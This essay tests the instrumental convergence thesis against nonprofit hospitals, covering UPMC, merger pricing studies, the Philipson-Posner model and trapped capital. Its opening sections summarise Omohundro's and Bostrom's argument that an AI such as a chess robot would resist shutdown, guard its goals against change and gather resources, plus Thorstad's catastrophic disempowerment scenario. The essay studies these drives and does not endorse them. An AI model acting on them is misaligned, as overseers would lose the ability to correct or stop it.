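# Do organizations with benign missions accumulate power? What hospitals, universities, foundations and mission-driven firms show about instrumental convergence

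## What instrumental convergence claims and what organizations can test

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with many different final goals will tend to pursue the same instrumental goals, such as money, influence and their own survival. Computer scientists and philosophers developed the idea to predict how advanced artificial intelligence might behave, when there was very little of it to observe. But the reasoning does not require the agent to be a machine, and organizations have pursued goals for centuries, with many leaving records. The most useful for testing the claim here are benign-mission organizations, meaning those whose stated purpose is the good of others, whatever their legal form. If even hospitals and charitable foundations tend to accumulate power, a harmless goal protects against power-seeking less than one might expect.

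UPMC, a hospital system and health insurer in Pittsburgh, is a good example of an organization with a benign mission that has grown very large. Its mission statement, as quoted in the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Commonwealth’s Petition to Modify Consent Decrees* (2019), commits it to a "high quality, cost effective and accessible health care system" that advances medical education and research. UPMC says it provides nearly $2 billion a year in community benefits, more than any other health system in Pennsylvania. It also describes itself as the state's largest nongovernment employer, with 100,000 staff and more than 40 hospitals. WPXI's *UPMC swings to $286M operating income after loss in 2024* reports that its 2025 revenue was a record $33.56 billion, with more coming from insurance ($17.6 billion) than from patient care ($13.01 billion).

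UPMC's size brought it into conflict with an insurer and then with the state. According to a timeline from the Pennsylvania Attorney General, in 2011 Highmark, a large health insurer, began competing with UPMC as a provider of care, and UPMC announced that it would stop accepting Highmark's patients when their contract ended. The state entered into consent decrees (court-enforceable agreements) with both companies in 2014 to protect patients' access. In February 2019 the attorney general, Josh Shapiro, asked a court to modify and extend the decrees. CBS News quoted him as saying that UPMC "is not fulfilling its obligation as a public charity." UPMC's lawyers replied that the state had accepted the legality of the refusal in 2014 and had no power to compel a contract. Shapiro's account is that of a litigant, but he also granted that UPMC had done significant good for the region, according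 to Pittsburgh City Paper's *PA AG Josh Shapiro sues UPMC*.

This organization does a great deal of good and has a great deal of power. Did its managers gather that power because it helps them heal people, or for some other reason? Would most organizations with benign missions do the same?

### The thesis

An agent wants a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps achieve something else. Most people who buy a plane ticket, for example, want it because it gets them to another city.

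The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave the modern argument its early form. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007), which appeared in conference proceedings in 2008, argues that AI systems with harmless goals can still cause harm. His stock example, used in *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), is a robot that wants only to play chess. If someone switches the robot off, it plays no more chess, so a capable enough robot has a reason to prevent that. If someone alters its goals so that it also plays checkers, it will play less chess, so it has a reason to resist the change. More computing power would improve its game, and so would money for chess books and tutors. The robot therefore has reasons to seek survival and wealth even though nobody programmed it to want either.

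Omohundro calls these tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. He lists self-improvement, clear and rational pursuit of goals, protection of those goals from tampering, self-protection, and the acquisition and efficient use of resources.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom took up the idea and named it instrumental convergence. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues that certain things would increase an agent's chances of reaching its goal across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. Filing a tax return helps with nearly any goal a person might have because it averts trouble, but no one feels a drive to file one.

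Bostrom's list has five entries. He wrote mainly about artificial agents, with some remarks on people, so the right-hand column below is an analogy.

| Convergent means | Bostrom's reason | A possible counterpart in an organization |
|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | An agent that still exists later can keep working on its goal | Reserves against a bad year |
| Goal-content integrity | An agent is more likely to achieve its present goal if it keeps that goal | A charter that later trustees cannot easily rewrite |
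| Cognitive enhancement | Better reasoning leads to better decisions | Hiring experts, collecting data |
| Technological perfection | Better methods turn the same inputs into more of what the agent values | New equipment and software |
| Resource acquisition | Resources feed almost any project | Revenue, land, an endowment |

Suppose an agent scores every possible outcome by how well it meets the agent's final goal, then picks the plan with the highest expected score. The best plan changes with the goal. A broad class of plans, such as those that involve gathering resources, is convergent if it contains the best plan for the great majority of goals. *Instrumental convergence*, an article on the online reference site Arbital, suggests 90% of goals as an admittedly arbitrary threshold. The agent doesn't need to value resources for their own sake, because it will gather them whenever the best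 plan for its goal includes doing so. This applies to benevolent goals too, since a benevolent agent with more resources can build a slightly larger and happier civilization.

Arbital also points out that an action can be better than doing nothing and still be worse than the alternatives. Paying $20,000 for a ticket to San Francisco is better than staying home if you want to get there, but somebody else is selling the ticket for $400. This is easy to overlook with organizations, where showing that power helps more than doing nothing is not enough. A hospital that buys its neighbor may well treat more patients than one that does nothing, but the purchase has to be compared with everything else the hospital could have done, such as signing a referral agreement with the neighbor and spending the purchase price on nurses.

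Bostrom adds qualifications that matter more for a hospital than for the superintelligent machines he mostly has in mind. An agent that can't easily acquire resources or put them to use may do better to leave them alone, and rivals may already have taken what was available. He observes that people usually seek far more than they need to live, largely for status and influence, and perhaps less often for altruistic ends. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow questions part of the list of instrumental goals itself. In a draft called *Instrumental Convergence?*, he finds support in decision theory for goal preservation and for keeping later choices open, but none for resource acquisition.

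### From useful to pursued

Bostrom's formulation runs from what would help an agent to what the agent will probably do. The philosopher David Thorstad thinks that this step hides most of the difficulty. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims:

- Goal Realization: several things would increase an agent's chances of achieving its final goal, across a wide range of goals and situations.
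- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue several such things.
- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, they would permanently disempower humanity.

He illustrates the gaps with his own finances. Money would undoubtedly help with many of his goals, and he very much hopes to receive his salary every month, but it does not follow that he would rob a bank tomorrow if he could get away with it. He also cares about other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law, and though he may sometimes compromise on these, he will not abandon them for a large gain. Agents have several goals at once, so they may reject a means that is extremely useful for one goal because it conflicts with others.

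How much of this could organizations test? Goal Realization hardly needs the help, though it's worth checking in any given case that additional money really does buy additional mission. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is out of reach, because no university is in a position to disempower humanity, whatever its trustees would like. That leaves Goal Pursuit, which is a claim about what agents do, and organizations are agents whose conduct we can look up. They can also tell us something about degree. Drawing a salary and robbing a bank are both ways of pursuing money, and a hospital that opens a second clinic is doing something rather different from one that uses its size to force prices up. (Thorstad also disputes a family of theorems meant to prove that power is useful for most goals, but those concern idealized decision problems, and no balance sheet will settle them.)

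The chess robot is dangerous because its goal gives no weight to anyone else. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) expects the net effect of the drives to be quite negative unless designers counter them with "prosocial terms", meaning goals that include the good of others. He also recommends a legal and enforcement structure. A charity already has both safeguards, since its mission is a prosocial term and tax authorities and attorneys general oversee it. On Omohundro's account, such an organization should still want resources but do much less damage in getting them. Serious harm by charities would therefore be more worrying than the same harm from a chess robot, while good behavior would tell us little about agents with neither safeguard.

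### What counts as power, and as a goal

Omohundro and Bostrom wrote about survival and resources and said little about power as such. Tarsney (2025) notes this in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* and suggests that many if not all of the convergent means are forms of power, since each increases an agent's ability to achieve its goals. An organization's power, accordingly, is its ability to achieve its goals across many situations. A dialysis machine makes a hospital better at dialysis, whereas ten million dollars in unrestricted cash could buy dialysis machines, pay for a lawsuit or help to buy a competitor. If the definition left out "across many situations", every improvement in an organization's work would count as a gain in power, and the claim that organizations seek power would be trivially true.

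Three things make up this ability, and each has a sign that outsiders can measure.

Resources are the money, property and people at an organization's disposal. The simplest sign of them is annual revenue, which is public for most nonprofits in the United States because federally tax-exempt organizations must file a yearly return, Form 990. The form covers their programs and finances and, as UPMC's *IRS Filings* explains, includes details of executive pay.

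Influence is the ability to change what others do, such as what an insurer pays, where a patient goes, or what a legislature passes. Market share is a rough sign of influence, because a patient can avoid one hospital among ten far more easily than one of two.

Entrenchment is how hard an organization is to close, replace or redirect. The sign of it is a long lifespan, especially survival after a founder dies, a main funder leaves or the original purpose no longer applies.

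These can change independently. A foundation with a fixed closing date can be rich and influential even though it has chosen not to entrench itself. They also can't sensibly be combined into one score. Tarsney proves that no notion of power that counts as a convergent goal can rank every pair of options without information about the agent's final goals. There may therefore be no general answer to whether a hospital with more cash and less market share has become more powerful.

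A hospital system's trustees, managers, doctors and donors want different things, and its decisions come out of their bargaining. Here, an organization's goal means the outcome its decisions tend to serve, judged across many decisions over many years. The mission statement is a first guess at that goal, but it can be a bad one.

### Power that serves the mission and power that harms it

A chess program usually protects its pawns, but it sacrifices one when that is the best route to checkmate. Arbital uses this example to show why protecting pawns isn't evidence of a built-in goal of keeping them. If protecting a pawn also helps the program win on 99 moves, those moves can't show whether its goal is to keep pawns or to win. The hundredth move can, if the program has to choose between keeping the pawn and winning.

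The same goes for organizations, and most of what follows depends on it. We can tell very little about why an organization grew from its growth alone. If an organization gathers power because it serves the mission, the case supports instrumental convergence. If it keeps or extends its power at the mission's expense, there is another explanation. The people in charge may have come to value power for itself, or may be looking after their own interests. Sociologists call it goal displacement when survival or growth replaces the mission as an organization's goal.

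A charity that keeps a fortune while the people it exists to help go without is poor evidence for instrumental convergence, though it looks like striking confirmation that everyone seeks power. An agent that wanted money only as a means would have spent some of it. A charity that raises more money, helps more people with it, and then raises more again is better evidence, though less dramatic.

Goal displacement may still be indirectly linked to convergence. Information is useful for almost any goal, and an ideal agent would seek it only for its uses, but people are also curious about useless things. Arbital's explanation is that natural selection gave people a separate drive for information because it had generally been useful to their ancestors. Organizations might similarly come to pursue growth for its own sake, if habits that once helped them survive outlast the reasons for them. This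 is a hypothesis about how power becomes a final goal, and evidence for it would not show that power was helping the mission.

In practice, it is hard to tell whether an action serves a mission or harms it. Trustees can nearly always say that today's sacrifice will help tomorrow's patients, and sometimes they are right. The answer also depends on whose good the mission covers. A chess robot that robs a bank serves its goal while harming people the goal doesn't cover, but a benign-mission organization may harm the people it exists to help. UPMC's refusal of Highmark's patients seems to harm the mission if the mission is accessible care for western Pennsylvania, as the mission statement suggests. If its managers were actually pursuing a strong UPMC, able to pay for research and good care for those inside its network, the same refusal might have served their goal. The public record of the dispute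 is compatible with either interpretation, so this one case cannot settle much.

### Five questions for every case

Each case that follows faces the same five questions. Few cases can answer all of them.

1. Does accumulation appear across different missions? Convergence is a claim about a wide range of goals. If hospitals, universities and foundations all gather power, that is roughly what Bostrom would predict. If only hospitals do, the cause probably lies in the business of running hospitals.

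2. Does the organization act differently from a profit-seeking counterpart? The comparison is possible because of the nondistribution constraint, the legal rule that a nonprofit may not pay its surplus out to owners. A nonprofit hospital may earn a surplus, even a huge one, but it has to keep the money or spend it on its work. A for-profit hospital across town does much the same work with a different final goal, at least on paper. If both gather power in the same way, that fits convergence, but it also fits a nonprofit whose managers are simply after money. What each does with the power helps to tell these apart, for example whether the nonprofit offers more care that loses money. The constraint also has a mechanical effect that has nothing to do with anyone's motives. A surplus that cannot leave as dividends tends to stay and become a larger organization.

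3. What does it do when it loses resources? An organization that values resources as a means should try to replace them, and meanwhile cut whatever contributes least to the mission. One that values its own size will protect its size and let the mission shrink. The trouble with ordinary comparisons is that rich and poor organizations differ in a hundred other ways, including how ambitious their managers are. Hence the value of a natural experiment, an outside event that changes an organization's circumstances much as an experimenter would. A stock market crash can cut a university's savings by a quarter without anyone on campus having chosen it. If universities that lost more then behave differently from similar ones that lost less, the loss is a plausible cause. It's never quite as clean as a laboratory, because a crash also frightens donors and squeezes students' families.

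4. Does it stop when more power no longer helps? Instrumental reasons run out when the next dollar or the next hospital costs more than it contributes. Bostrom's example of an agent that gives up a useful means is the sea squirt. The larva swims about until it finds a suitable rock, fixes itself there for good, and digests part of its own brain, having little further use for it. An organization that behaved like the sea squirt would slow its growth, or give money away, once growth had stopped serving the mission.

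5. Does it stop when the goal is met? One would think that an agent with a finishable goal has no use for resources after finishing. Bostrom shows that this is too quick. An agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips could make them and then go on acquiring resources in order to check its count, and then to check it again, as long as doing so cost it nothing that it cared about. For a charity, carrying on does have a cost, because the donations and staff could go to some other cause. So a charity that finishes its job and keeps raising money for the old purpose is poor evidence for convergence. One that takes up a new purpose is harder to classify. It may be putting a working organization to good use, or its staff may have gone looking for a reason to stay open.

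### Rival explanations

Organizations can also gather power for reasons that have little to do with instrumental convergence. Four come up again and again:

- Managers' interests: bigger organizations tend to pay their leaders more, and the nondistribution constraint forbids dividends, not large salaries. At UPMC, 47 employees earned at least $1 million in 2024, according to Mamula (2026), in *UPMC’s missing millionaires*.
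- Competition: a hospital may grow because its rivals and the insurers it bargains with are growing, and standing still would mean closing.
- Law and donors: tax rules can make it cheap to hold wealth, and donors often attach conditions that stop an organization from spending what they gave.
- Selection effects: a pattern can appear because only the organizations that grew or survived get noticed. UPMC is in this section because it is large, and the small Pennsylvania hospitals that never sought power, or sought it and failed, are not.

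## Nonprofit hospitals that merge and raise prices

Hospital mergers are common enough to show whether nonprofits and for-profits use power differently. *Antitrust in the Not-For-Profit Sector* (Philipson and Posner, 2006) reports about a thousand hospital mergers in the 1990s, in an industry of about 5,000 hospitals, about 60% of them nonprofit. Nonprofits appeared in 17 of the 37 hospital cases that federal antitrust agencies had brought since 1980.

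Those agencies object to a merger when they expect it to create market power, the ability to set prices above the competitive level. An insurer that sells coverage in a town with two hospitals can threaten to send its customers to the cheaper one. After the hospitals merge, the insurer has to accept the new owner's price or make its customers drive a long way to another hospital. Most economists would expect a for-profit owner to use this position to raise prices. In the 1990s, American judges disagreed about whether a nonprofit owner would do the same.

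### Why a nonprofit might hold back

The case for trusting nonprofits starts with the nondistribution constraint, which stops anyone from taking the surplus home and so leaves little reason to overcharge patients. Local control may also help. *The Competitive Effects of Not-for-Profit Hospital Mergers* (Vita and Sacher, 2001) describes the economist William Lynk's idea that a hospital sponsored and run by the local community might work like a consumer cooperative, where the people who set the prices also pay them. In *Property Rights and the Presumptions of Merger Analysis* (1994), Lynk complained that merger analysts usually ask when a firm that wants to raise its price will be unable to, whereas he wanted to know when a firm that can raise its price will choose not to.

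Courts disagreed about this kind of reasoning. Philipson and Posner list four federal rulings between 1989 and 1997 in which judges found it persuasive. The trial judge in a case about hospitals in Rockford, Illinois, did not, and ruled that nonprofit status would not necessarily prevent anticompetitive conduct. Richard Posner, who later wrote the paper with Philipson, was the judge on appeal in 1990. Capps quotes his opinion in *For-Profit and Non-Profit Pricing*, a set of slides for federal hearings. Posner called the link between prices and the number of hospitals a "studiable hypothesis", but thought the existing research was inconclusive.

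In *Nonprofit Hospital Mergers and the Exercise of Market Power*, Lynk (1995) estimated how mergers would change prices by comparing California hospitals that had different market shares and faced different degrees of concentration, rather than by following actual mergers. Using 1989 data, he estimated that a merger of for-profit hospitals would raise prices by 8.7%, while a merger of private nonprofits would lower them by 4.1%. He presented these results again in *Joint FTC/DOJ Hearings on Health Care And Competition Law and Policy* (Lynk, 2003). Mergers can reduce costs as well as competition, so a nonprofit that passed on the savings and didn't use its market power would charge less.

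In 1996, soon after the study appeared, a federal judge declined to block a merger of two nonprofit hospitals in Grand Rapids, Michigan, citing Lynk's finding that concentration among nonprofits was associated with lower prices.

Dranove and Ludwick (1999), in *Competition and Pricing by Nonprofit Hospitals*, thought that Lynk's method probably gave biased estimates. Lynk had calculated the effect of a merger from the relationship between market share and price. But a hospital may have a large share because it is cheap, so large shares could go with low prices even if market power pushed prices up. Hospitals also differ in quality and in how sick their patients are, and both can be related to market share. After correcting for these problems, Dranove and Ludwick found that nonprofit mergers were associated with higher prices.

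A study by Keeler, Melnick and Zwanziger, which Lynk included in his own slides, gives some support to each side. They estimated that a nonprofit merger would have raised prices by 0.3% in 1986, 2.8% in 1989, 3.9% in 1992 and 5.1% in 1994. The estimates for for-profit mergers were about 10 to 14 percentage points higher throughout. Nonprofits therefore seemed to use their market power less than for-profits did, but they used it more over time.

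### What a hospital that cares about patients would do

In a theoretical analysis, Philipson and Posner asked whether a hospital that really values treating people would still gain from market power.

In their model a donor runs the hospital and has a utility function u(m, y), a score for how well things are going by the donor's own standard. Here y is the hospital's output, which we can think of as the number of patients it treats, and m is the money the donor keeps for other purposes. Both raise the score. The donor faces a budget:

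m + c(y) = m₀ + p(y)·y

The left side is what the donor keeps plus the cost of treating y patients. The right side is the donor's outside income, m₀, plus what patients pay. If fees don't cover costs, the donor makes up the difference. In Philipson and Posner's model, the donor can value output for any reason, such as compassion, a wish to look generous, or a fear of getting the disease that the hospital studies.

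A profit-seeker treats more patients until the next one would bring in no more than it costs. This donor goes further, and stops when the money lost on one more patient just outweighs the value of treating that patient. For a hospital with competitors, that gives the mark-up condition (with s standing for market share):

p(1 − s|ε|) = c′ − u_y/u_m

- p is the price, and c′ is the cost of treating one more patient.
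- |ε| is the percentage by which the market price must fall for patients to take up 1% more treatment.
- s is the hospital's share of the market, close to 0 for one hospital among very many and equal to 1 for a monopolist.
- u_y/u_m is the amount of money the hospital would give up in order to treat one more patient. For a pure profit-seeker it is zero.

Caring about patients appears only on the right side, where it has the same effect as a lower cost. Merging raises s on the left side. A hospital with a tiny share ignores its effect on the market price, but one with a large share knows that treating more patients will lower the price its other patients pay, so it treats fewer. Good intentions lower a hospital's price at any given market share, but they don't remove this reason to hold back output.

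Suppose two hospitals serve a town where patients take up Y treatments in total when the price is 100 − Y, and each treatment costs the hospital 20. Each hospital decides how many patients to treat while taking the other's number as given, as in the standard Cournot model of competition between a few firms. Each tries to maximize its profit plus 30 for every patient it treats itself.

A hospital that treats y patients then scores (100 − Y − 20)y + 30y, or (110 − Y)y, where Y is the number of patients at both hospitals. Its score is highest when 110 − Y − y = 0. The two hospitals are alike, so Y is 2y, and each treats 36.7 patients at a price of 26.7. Their combined score is 2,689. If they merge, the single owner scores (110 − Y)Y, which is highest when Y is 55. The price rises to 45 and the score to 3,025.

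The merged hospital treats about 18 fewer patients, which it values as a loss of 550. It also makes 886 more, so by its own standard the merger is an improvement.

Two profit-seeking hospitals in the same town would charge 46.7 before merging and 60 afterwards. The benign pair charges less in both situations, and even its monopoly price is slightly below what competing profit-seekers would charge. But it raises its price by 18.3 when it merges, against 13.3 for the profit-seekers. Patients also lose more from the merger. Their surplus, meaning the gap between what treatment is worth to them and what they pay, falls by 1,176 with the benign pair and by 622 with the profit-seekers. Philipson and Posner draw the general lesson that monopoly can do more damage when the monopolist is altruistic, because there was more output to lose. (This depends on the shape of demand, and it holds when demand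 is a straight line, as here.)

Small for-profit competitors limit a merged nonprofit's power to raise prices, but not enough to keep it in check. Philipson and Posner consider a market in which two nonprofits have 40% each and for-profits have the rest. If the nonprofits raise their price, the for-profits can take on some of the patients who leave. Under moderate assumptions about how easily the for-profits can expand, a 1% price rise drives away 4% of each nonprofit's patients before a merger but only 1.5% after it.

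### What the mission counts

So far we have assumed that each hospital values only the patients it treats itself. Philipson and Posner show that the result can reverse if a hospital instead cares about how many people in the town get treatment, whoever provides it.

Suppose that each hospital values every treatment in the town at 50, including its competitor's. Before a merger, each hospital ignores the value that the other places on its treatments. The price is 13.3, already below the cost of 20, and donors cover the loss. After a merger, the owner counts both hospitals' values, treats more patients, and charges only 10. Donors then pay a total of 900, up from 578.

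| What each hospital values | Price before merger | Price after merger | Combined score before | Combined score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money only | 46.7 | 60 | 1,422 | 1,600 |
| Money, plus 30 for each patient of its own | 26.7 | 45 | 2,689 | 3,025 |
| Money, plus 30 for each patient in town | 26.7 | 30 | 4,889 | 4,900 |
| Money, plus 50 for each patient in town | 13.3 | 10 | 8,089 | 8,100 |

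All four pairs gain by merging, as instrumental convergence would lead us to expect, but their effects on patients are very different. The two middle rows are the fairest comparison, because the hospitals care equally strongly and start from the same price. When the hospitals count the whole town's patients, the price rises by 3.3 instead of 18.3. In this town the merger lowers the price once each hospital values a treatment at more than 40. The same distinction matters for AI systems that share a goal.

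The favorable result in the last row also assumes that the merged hospital inherits both sets of values, and so values each treatment at 100. That is reasonable if there were two groups of donors and both keep giving. If a single new board values each treatment at only 50, the merger raises the price from 13.3 to 35.

Philipson and Posner suggest looking at who donates to decide which row real hospitals belong in. Grateful patients give to the hospital that treated them, much as alumni give to their own university, which suggests that donors care about that institution's output in particular. Donations to the Red Cross are more like support for a whole field. This evidence suggests that most hospitals belong with the pair that merges and charges 45, though a donor's loyalty is only a rough guide to what a hospital's managers want.

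This model is imperfect evidence about instrumental goals because the donor values money for its own sake, or at least for purposes outside the hospital. If the two hospitals instead wanted only to treat as many patients as they could without making a loss, they would charge 20 both before and after the merger and leave their market power unused. A hospital has reason to raise its price only if it has some other use for the money.

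Charity care can be that use. Imagine a hospital whose mission is to treat the poor and which gives no weight to insured patients. Philipson and Posner show that it will make as much profit from the insured as it can, as long as treating one group doesn't change the cost of treating the other. In the example, it would charge insured patients the full 60 after a merger, as a profit-seeker would. This is a pure case of instrumental convergence, since the hospital wants the profit only to treat the poor. Some of the gain may never reach them, though, because donors can give less when the hospital earns more.

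### A merger in Santa Cruz

In March 1990 Dominican Santa Cruz Hospital, a 259-bed Catholic nonprofit, bought the only other hospital in the city of Santa Cruz, California, a 180-bed for-profit two miles away. Within five months it turned the building into a nursing home and rehabilitation center. Its only remaining competitor in the county was Watsonville Community Hospital, 14 miles south. Watsonville was a locally sponsored nonprofit, the type that should behave like a consumer cooperative.

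The merger increased concentration enough that regulators would ordinarily have tried to stop it. About 97% of Santa Cruz residents who needed a hospital bed found one in the county, and Dominican's share of patient-days there rose from 62% to about 73%. The usual measure of concentration, the sum of the squares of the hospitals' percentage shares, rose from roughly 4,620 to 6,350. Under the guidelines of the time, regulators presumed harm from an increase of more than 100 if it left the total above 1,800. But the deal was too small for the law to require advance notice, and the Federal Trade Commission could not act until the hospitals had completed it. The commission settled for Dominican's promise to seek approval before buying any more hospitals in the county.

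Vita and Sacher used the merger as a natural experiment. They took quarterly data from 1986 to 1996 on what each hospital received for a privately insured admission, after discounts. They compared Dominican and Watsonville with 16 California hospitals of similar size that had not merged with a local competitor, and adjusted for how sick patients were, how long they stayed, local wages and other factors. After the merger, Dominican's price was $1,005 per admission higher than it would otherwise have been, and Watsonville's was $672 higher. These increases were large relative to average prices over the period, about $4,400 at Dominican and $3,900 at Watsonville.

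The estimates are not very precise. If the merger had made no difference, price increases this large would still turn up about 6% of the time for Dominican and 10% for Watsonville. An earthquake also hit the area in October 1989, a few months before the merger, which makes the two effects hard to separate. Vita and Sacher allowed for the earthquake and noted that Watsonville treated more patients after it, so a loss of capacity probably doesn't explain the higher prices there.

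Higher prices might reflect better care, so Vita and Sacher looked for signs that quality had improved. Better care generally takes more staff or equipment, which should raise spending per patient. Spending rose by only $173 per admission at Dominican and $79 at Watsonville, and neither increase was statistically distinguishable from zero. Better care should also have persuaded more county residents to stay in the county for treatment, but the proportion who did so seems to have fallen slightly. The hospitals had defended the merger by promising lower costs, not better care, and lower costs should have reduced prices.

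Watsonville's price is perhaps the most telling detail, since Watsonville took no part in the merger. If Dominican had simply become a better hospital, Watsonville would have had to improve or charge less to keep its patients. Instead, it charged more and spent about the same. A competing hospital with 21 staffed beds opened in 1996, but prices did not come down.

Vita and Sacher could not rule out some improvement in quality, but concluded that it could not explain the whole price rise. They studied a single merger, and the hospital that disappeared was a for-profit, so it isn't a pure case of nonprofits merging. Still, two nonprofits in the study charged more once they had less competition.

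### Do other hospitals behave the same way?

Studies using different methods suggest that nonprofit hospitals use market power to raise prices. Simpson and Shin, in *Do Nonprofit Hospitals Exercise Market Power?* (1998), found that California nonprofits with more market power charged more, whether market power was measured by the concentration of hospitals in a county or by the distance to the nearest competitor. In a 2002 manuscript quoted by Capps, Gaynor and Vogt estimated that nonprofits had lower prices than for-profits but higher mark-ups over their costs, which is close to what Philipson and Posner's model predicts. Gaynor and Vogt also simulated a 1997 merger of two hospital chains that created a near monopoly in San Luis Obispo County. They predicted that prices there would rise by up to 58%, and that the rise would not be much smaller if the chains were nonprofit.

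Nonprofits' lower prices may explain some of the earlier optimism. A 1987 study by Monica Noether, one of several that Lynk cites, found that for-profit hospitals charged 13% more on average. Lower prices don't show that nonprofits won't exploit their patients, because a hospital can charge less than its for-profit neighbor and still raise its price when the neighbor disappears, as the benign pair in the example does.

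Not every study agrees. Lynk also cites work by Spang, Bazzoli and Arnould on mergers from 1989 to 1997, in which prices at merging nonprofits fell by 9.6% compared with hospitals that didn't merge, while prices at merging for-profits rose by 26%. Capps reviewed much of the same literature at the same hearings and concluded that nonprofits use market power much as for-profits do. His reading seems better, since studies of nonprofits that gain market power in concentrated areas mostly find higher prices. But the evidence that nonprofits raise prices somewhat less than for-profits do is harder to dismiss.

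*The Corporatization of Independent Hospitals* (Andreyeva, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) reports that the share of American hospital beds belonging to multi-hospital systems rose from 58% in 2000 to 81% in 2020. It also found that prices rose more at independent hospitals that joined systems between 2012 and 2018 than at similar hospitals that stayed independent. Costs fell at the hospitals that joined, mainly because they cut staff. Operating profits rose at the 101 hospitals in the study, according to *Economic Impact of Hospital Acquisitions*, NBER's summary of the same work.

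Hospitals have also been buying doctors' practices. Cooper, Craig and colleagues (2025), in *Are Hospital Acquisitions of Physician Practices Anticompetitive?*, combined a list of purchases with a large national insurer's claims for childbirth. On average, hospital prices rose by 3.3% after a purchase and physicians' prices by 15.1%, with no discernible change in quality. The increase in hospital prices was about $475 per birth within two years, according to Axios' *Hospitals scoop up physician practices, driving prices up* (2025). As in Santa Cruz, nearly all the deals were too small for the law to require advance notice.

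Cooper and colleagues also tested why prices rose. A hospital that owns the local obstetricians can make it harder for rival hospitals to get patients, which economists call foreclosure. It can also bargain harder with an insurer, because patients who can't see one of its doctors may go to another of its doctors, which is called recapture. Prices rose more where there was more room for foreclosure or recapture. Fierce Healthcare's *Hospitals' physician practice acquisitions reduce competition, raise prices, analysis finds* reports that doctors who already worked for a hospital charged 9% more after it bought further practices in their specialty, although nothing had changed for them except how much competition they faced.

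An earlier study, *The effect of hospital acquisitions of physician practices on prices and spending* (2018), found that prices rose by an average of 14.1% for the doctors whom hospitals acquired. It attributes nearly half of that rise to hospitals taking advantage of payment rules. The rest more likely reflects bargaining power, and prices did rise more where the hospital had a larger market share.

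*Mergers with Intermediation*, a 2026 working paper, looks at mergers between hospitals that are too far apart to compete for patients. Prices often rise at the acquired hospital, but the usual explanations based on market power don't account for this. Some of the increases occur where insurers sell to employers that have workers in both areas and so want both hospitals in their plan.

The recent studies add less to the comparison between nonprofits and for-profits than their size suggests. The headline figures in Andreyeva and colleagues and in Cooper and colleagues are averages over all the hospitals studied, with no separate estimate for nonprofits, and the work on distant mergers is about geography rather than ownership. Since most American hospitals are nonprofit, for-profits alone are unlikely to account for these averages, though it's possible because the hospitals that make acquisitions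 may not be typical.

The researchers Mark Pauly and Lawton Burns reviewed the research on hospital mergers and quality in September 2025. Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospital mergers don't improve quality* reports that they found no improvement in death rates, complications or patient satisfaction after mergers, and that quality declined in some cases. In an interview, Penn LDI's *From Secret Health Care Prices to Too Much Information*, they advise regulators to treat nonprofit and for-profit mergers alike because they see no evidence that ownership makes a difference.

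### What the extra money buys

A nonprofit that raises prices hasn't necessarily abandoned its mission. A hospital that overcharges insured patients to treat the poor is pursuing its mission aggressively, and differs from a business only in how it spends the money.

Nonprofit hospitals get tax advantages in return for socially useful work. One could argue on the same grounds that regulators should let them have some market power, provided that they use the proceeds to help the poor. *Antitrust Treatment of Nonprofits* (Capps, Carlton and David, 2020) tested whether they do, using California data from 2001 to 2011. It found no evidence that nonprofits that gained market power expanded charity care or unprofitable services more than for-profits in the same position.

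The test concerns changes in charity care, so a nonprofit may still provide a good deal of it whether or not it has competitors. But the finding counts against the idea that nonprofits gather market power in order to provide more. Thorstad distinguishes between means that would help agents achieve their goals and means that agents actually pursue. Higher prices would help a hospital treat the poor, and nonprofits do seem to pursue higher prices, but in California treating the poor doesn't seem to have been the reason.

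Even if a hospital spent the money on the poor, raising prices would be an inefficient way to get it. Capps notes that high prices drive away some patients who would have paid the cost of their care, so the public loses more than the hospital gains. Much of the money also comes from people who never chose to contribute. Fierce Healthcare's *Hospitals' merger-fueled price increases force local employers to lay off staff* describes research in which a 1% rise in health care prices reduced payroll and employment at employers outside health care by about 0.4%, losses that a hospital would have no reason to notice if it considered only its own patients.

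A hospital might consider other things part of its mission besides charity care and unprofitable services. It could spend the extra revenue on medical research or newer equipment, or save it for a bad year. It could equally spend the money on higher salaries or the next acquisition. Capps and colleagues' two measures can't distinguish between these uses.

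## Nonprofit hospitals that lose patients or savings

Nonprofit hospitals with market power tend to raise prices, but this doesn't show what they want the money for. Their response to losses may show more. A hospital that values beds only for treating patients should give up beds that nobody needs, while one that values its own size would keep them.

Demand for overnight care at American hospitals fell for two decades after 1980, probably because medical techniques improved and insurers began to manage care more tightly. In 2008, a stock market crash destroyed part of many hospitals' savings.

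### Trapped capital

Between 1980 and 1999, the number of days that patients spent in American hospitals each year fell by 45.4%, from about 294 million to 161 million. The number of beds fell by only 24.7%. Hansmann, Kessler and McClellan (2002), in *Ownership Form and Trapped Capital in the Hospital Industry*, suggest that the nonprofit form may explain much of this difference. Their argument has four steps:

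1. A nonprofit has no owners, so nobody can insist that it earn a return on its buildings and equipment.
2. When it makes a surplus, its managers can put all of it back into the hospital, and can go on expanding until further investment earns nothing.
3. When it makes a loss, they can keep the beds open by spending its savings.
4. Nobody can buy the hospital against the managers' wishes and replace them. Managers of for-profit companies build empires too, but they risk a hostile takeover, and in the 1980s many such takeovers were partly a response to excess capacity.

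Money that enters a nonprofit hospital therefore tends to stay there, even when it would do more good elsewhere.

Managers may do all this unselfishly, sincerely believing that they have a duty to turn every dollar into as much hospital care as possible, much like the hospital in Philipson and Posner's model that counts only the patients it treats itself. They could cut prices instead, but insurers pay most of the bills, and managers have little motivation to save insurers money. They could also give the surplus to a charity with more urgent needs. Doctors who use the hospital's facilities press it not to shrink because they may lose income if it does.

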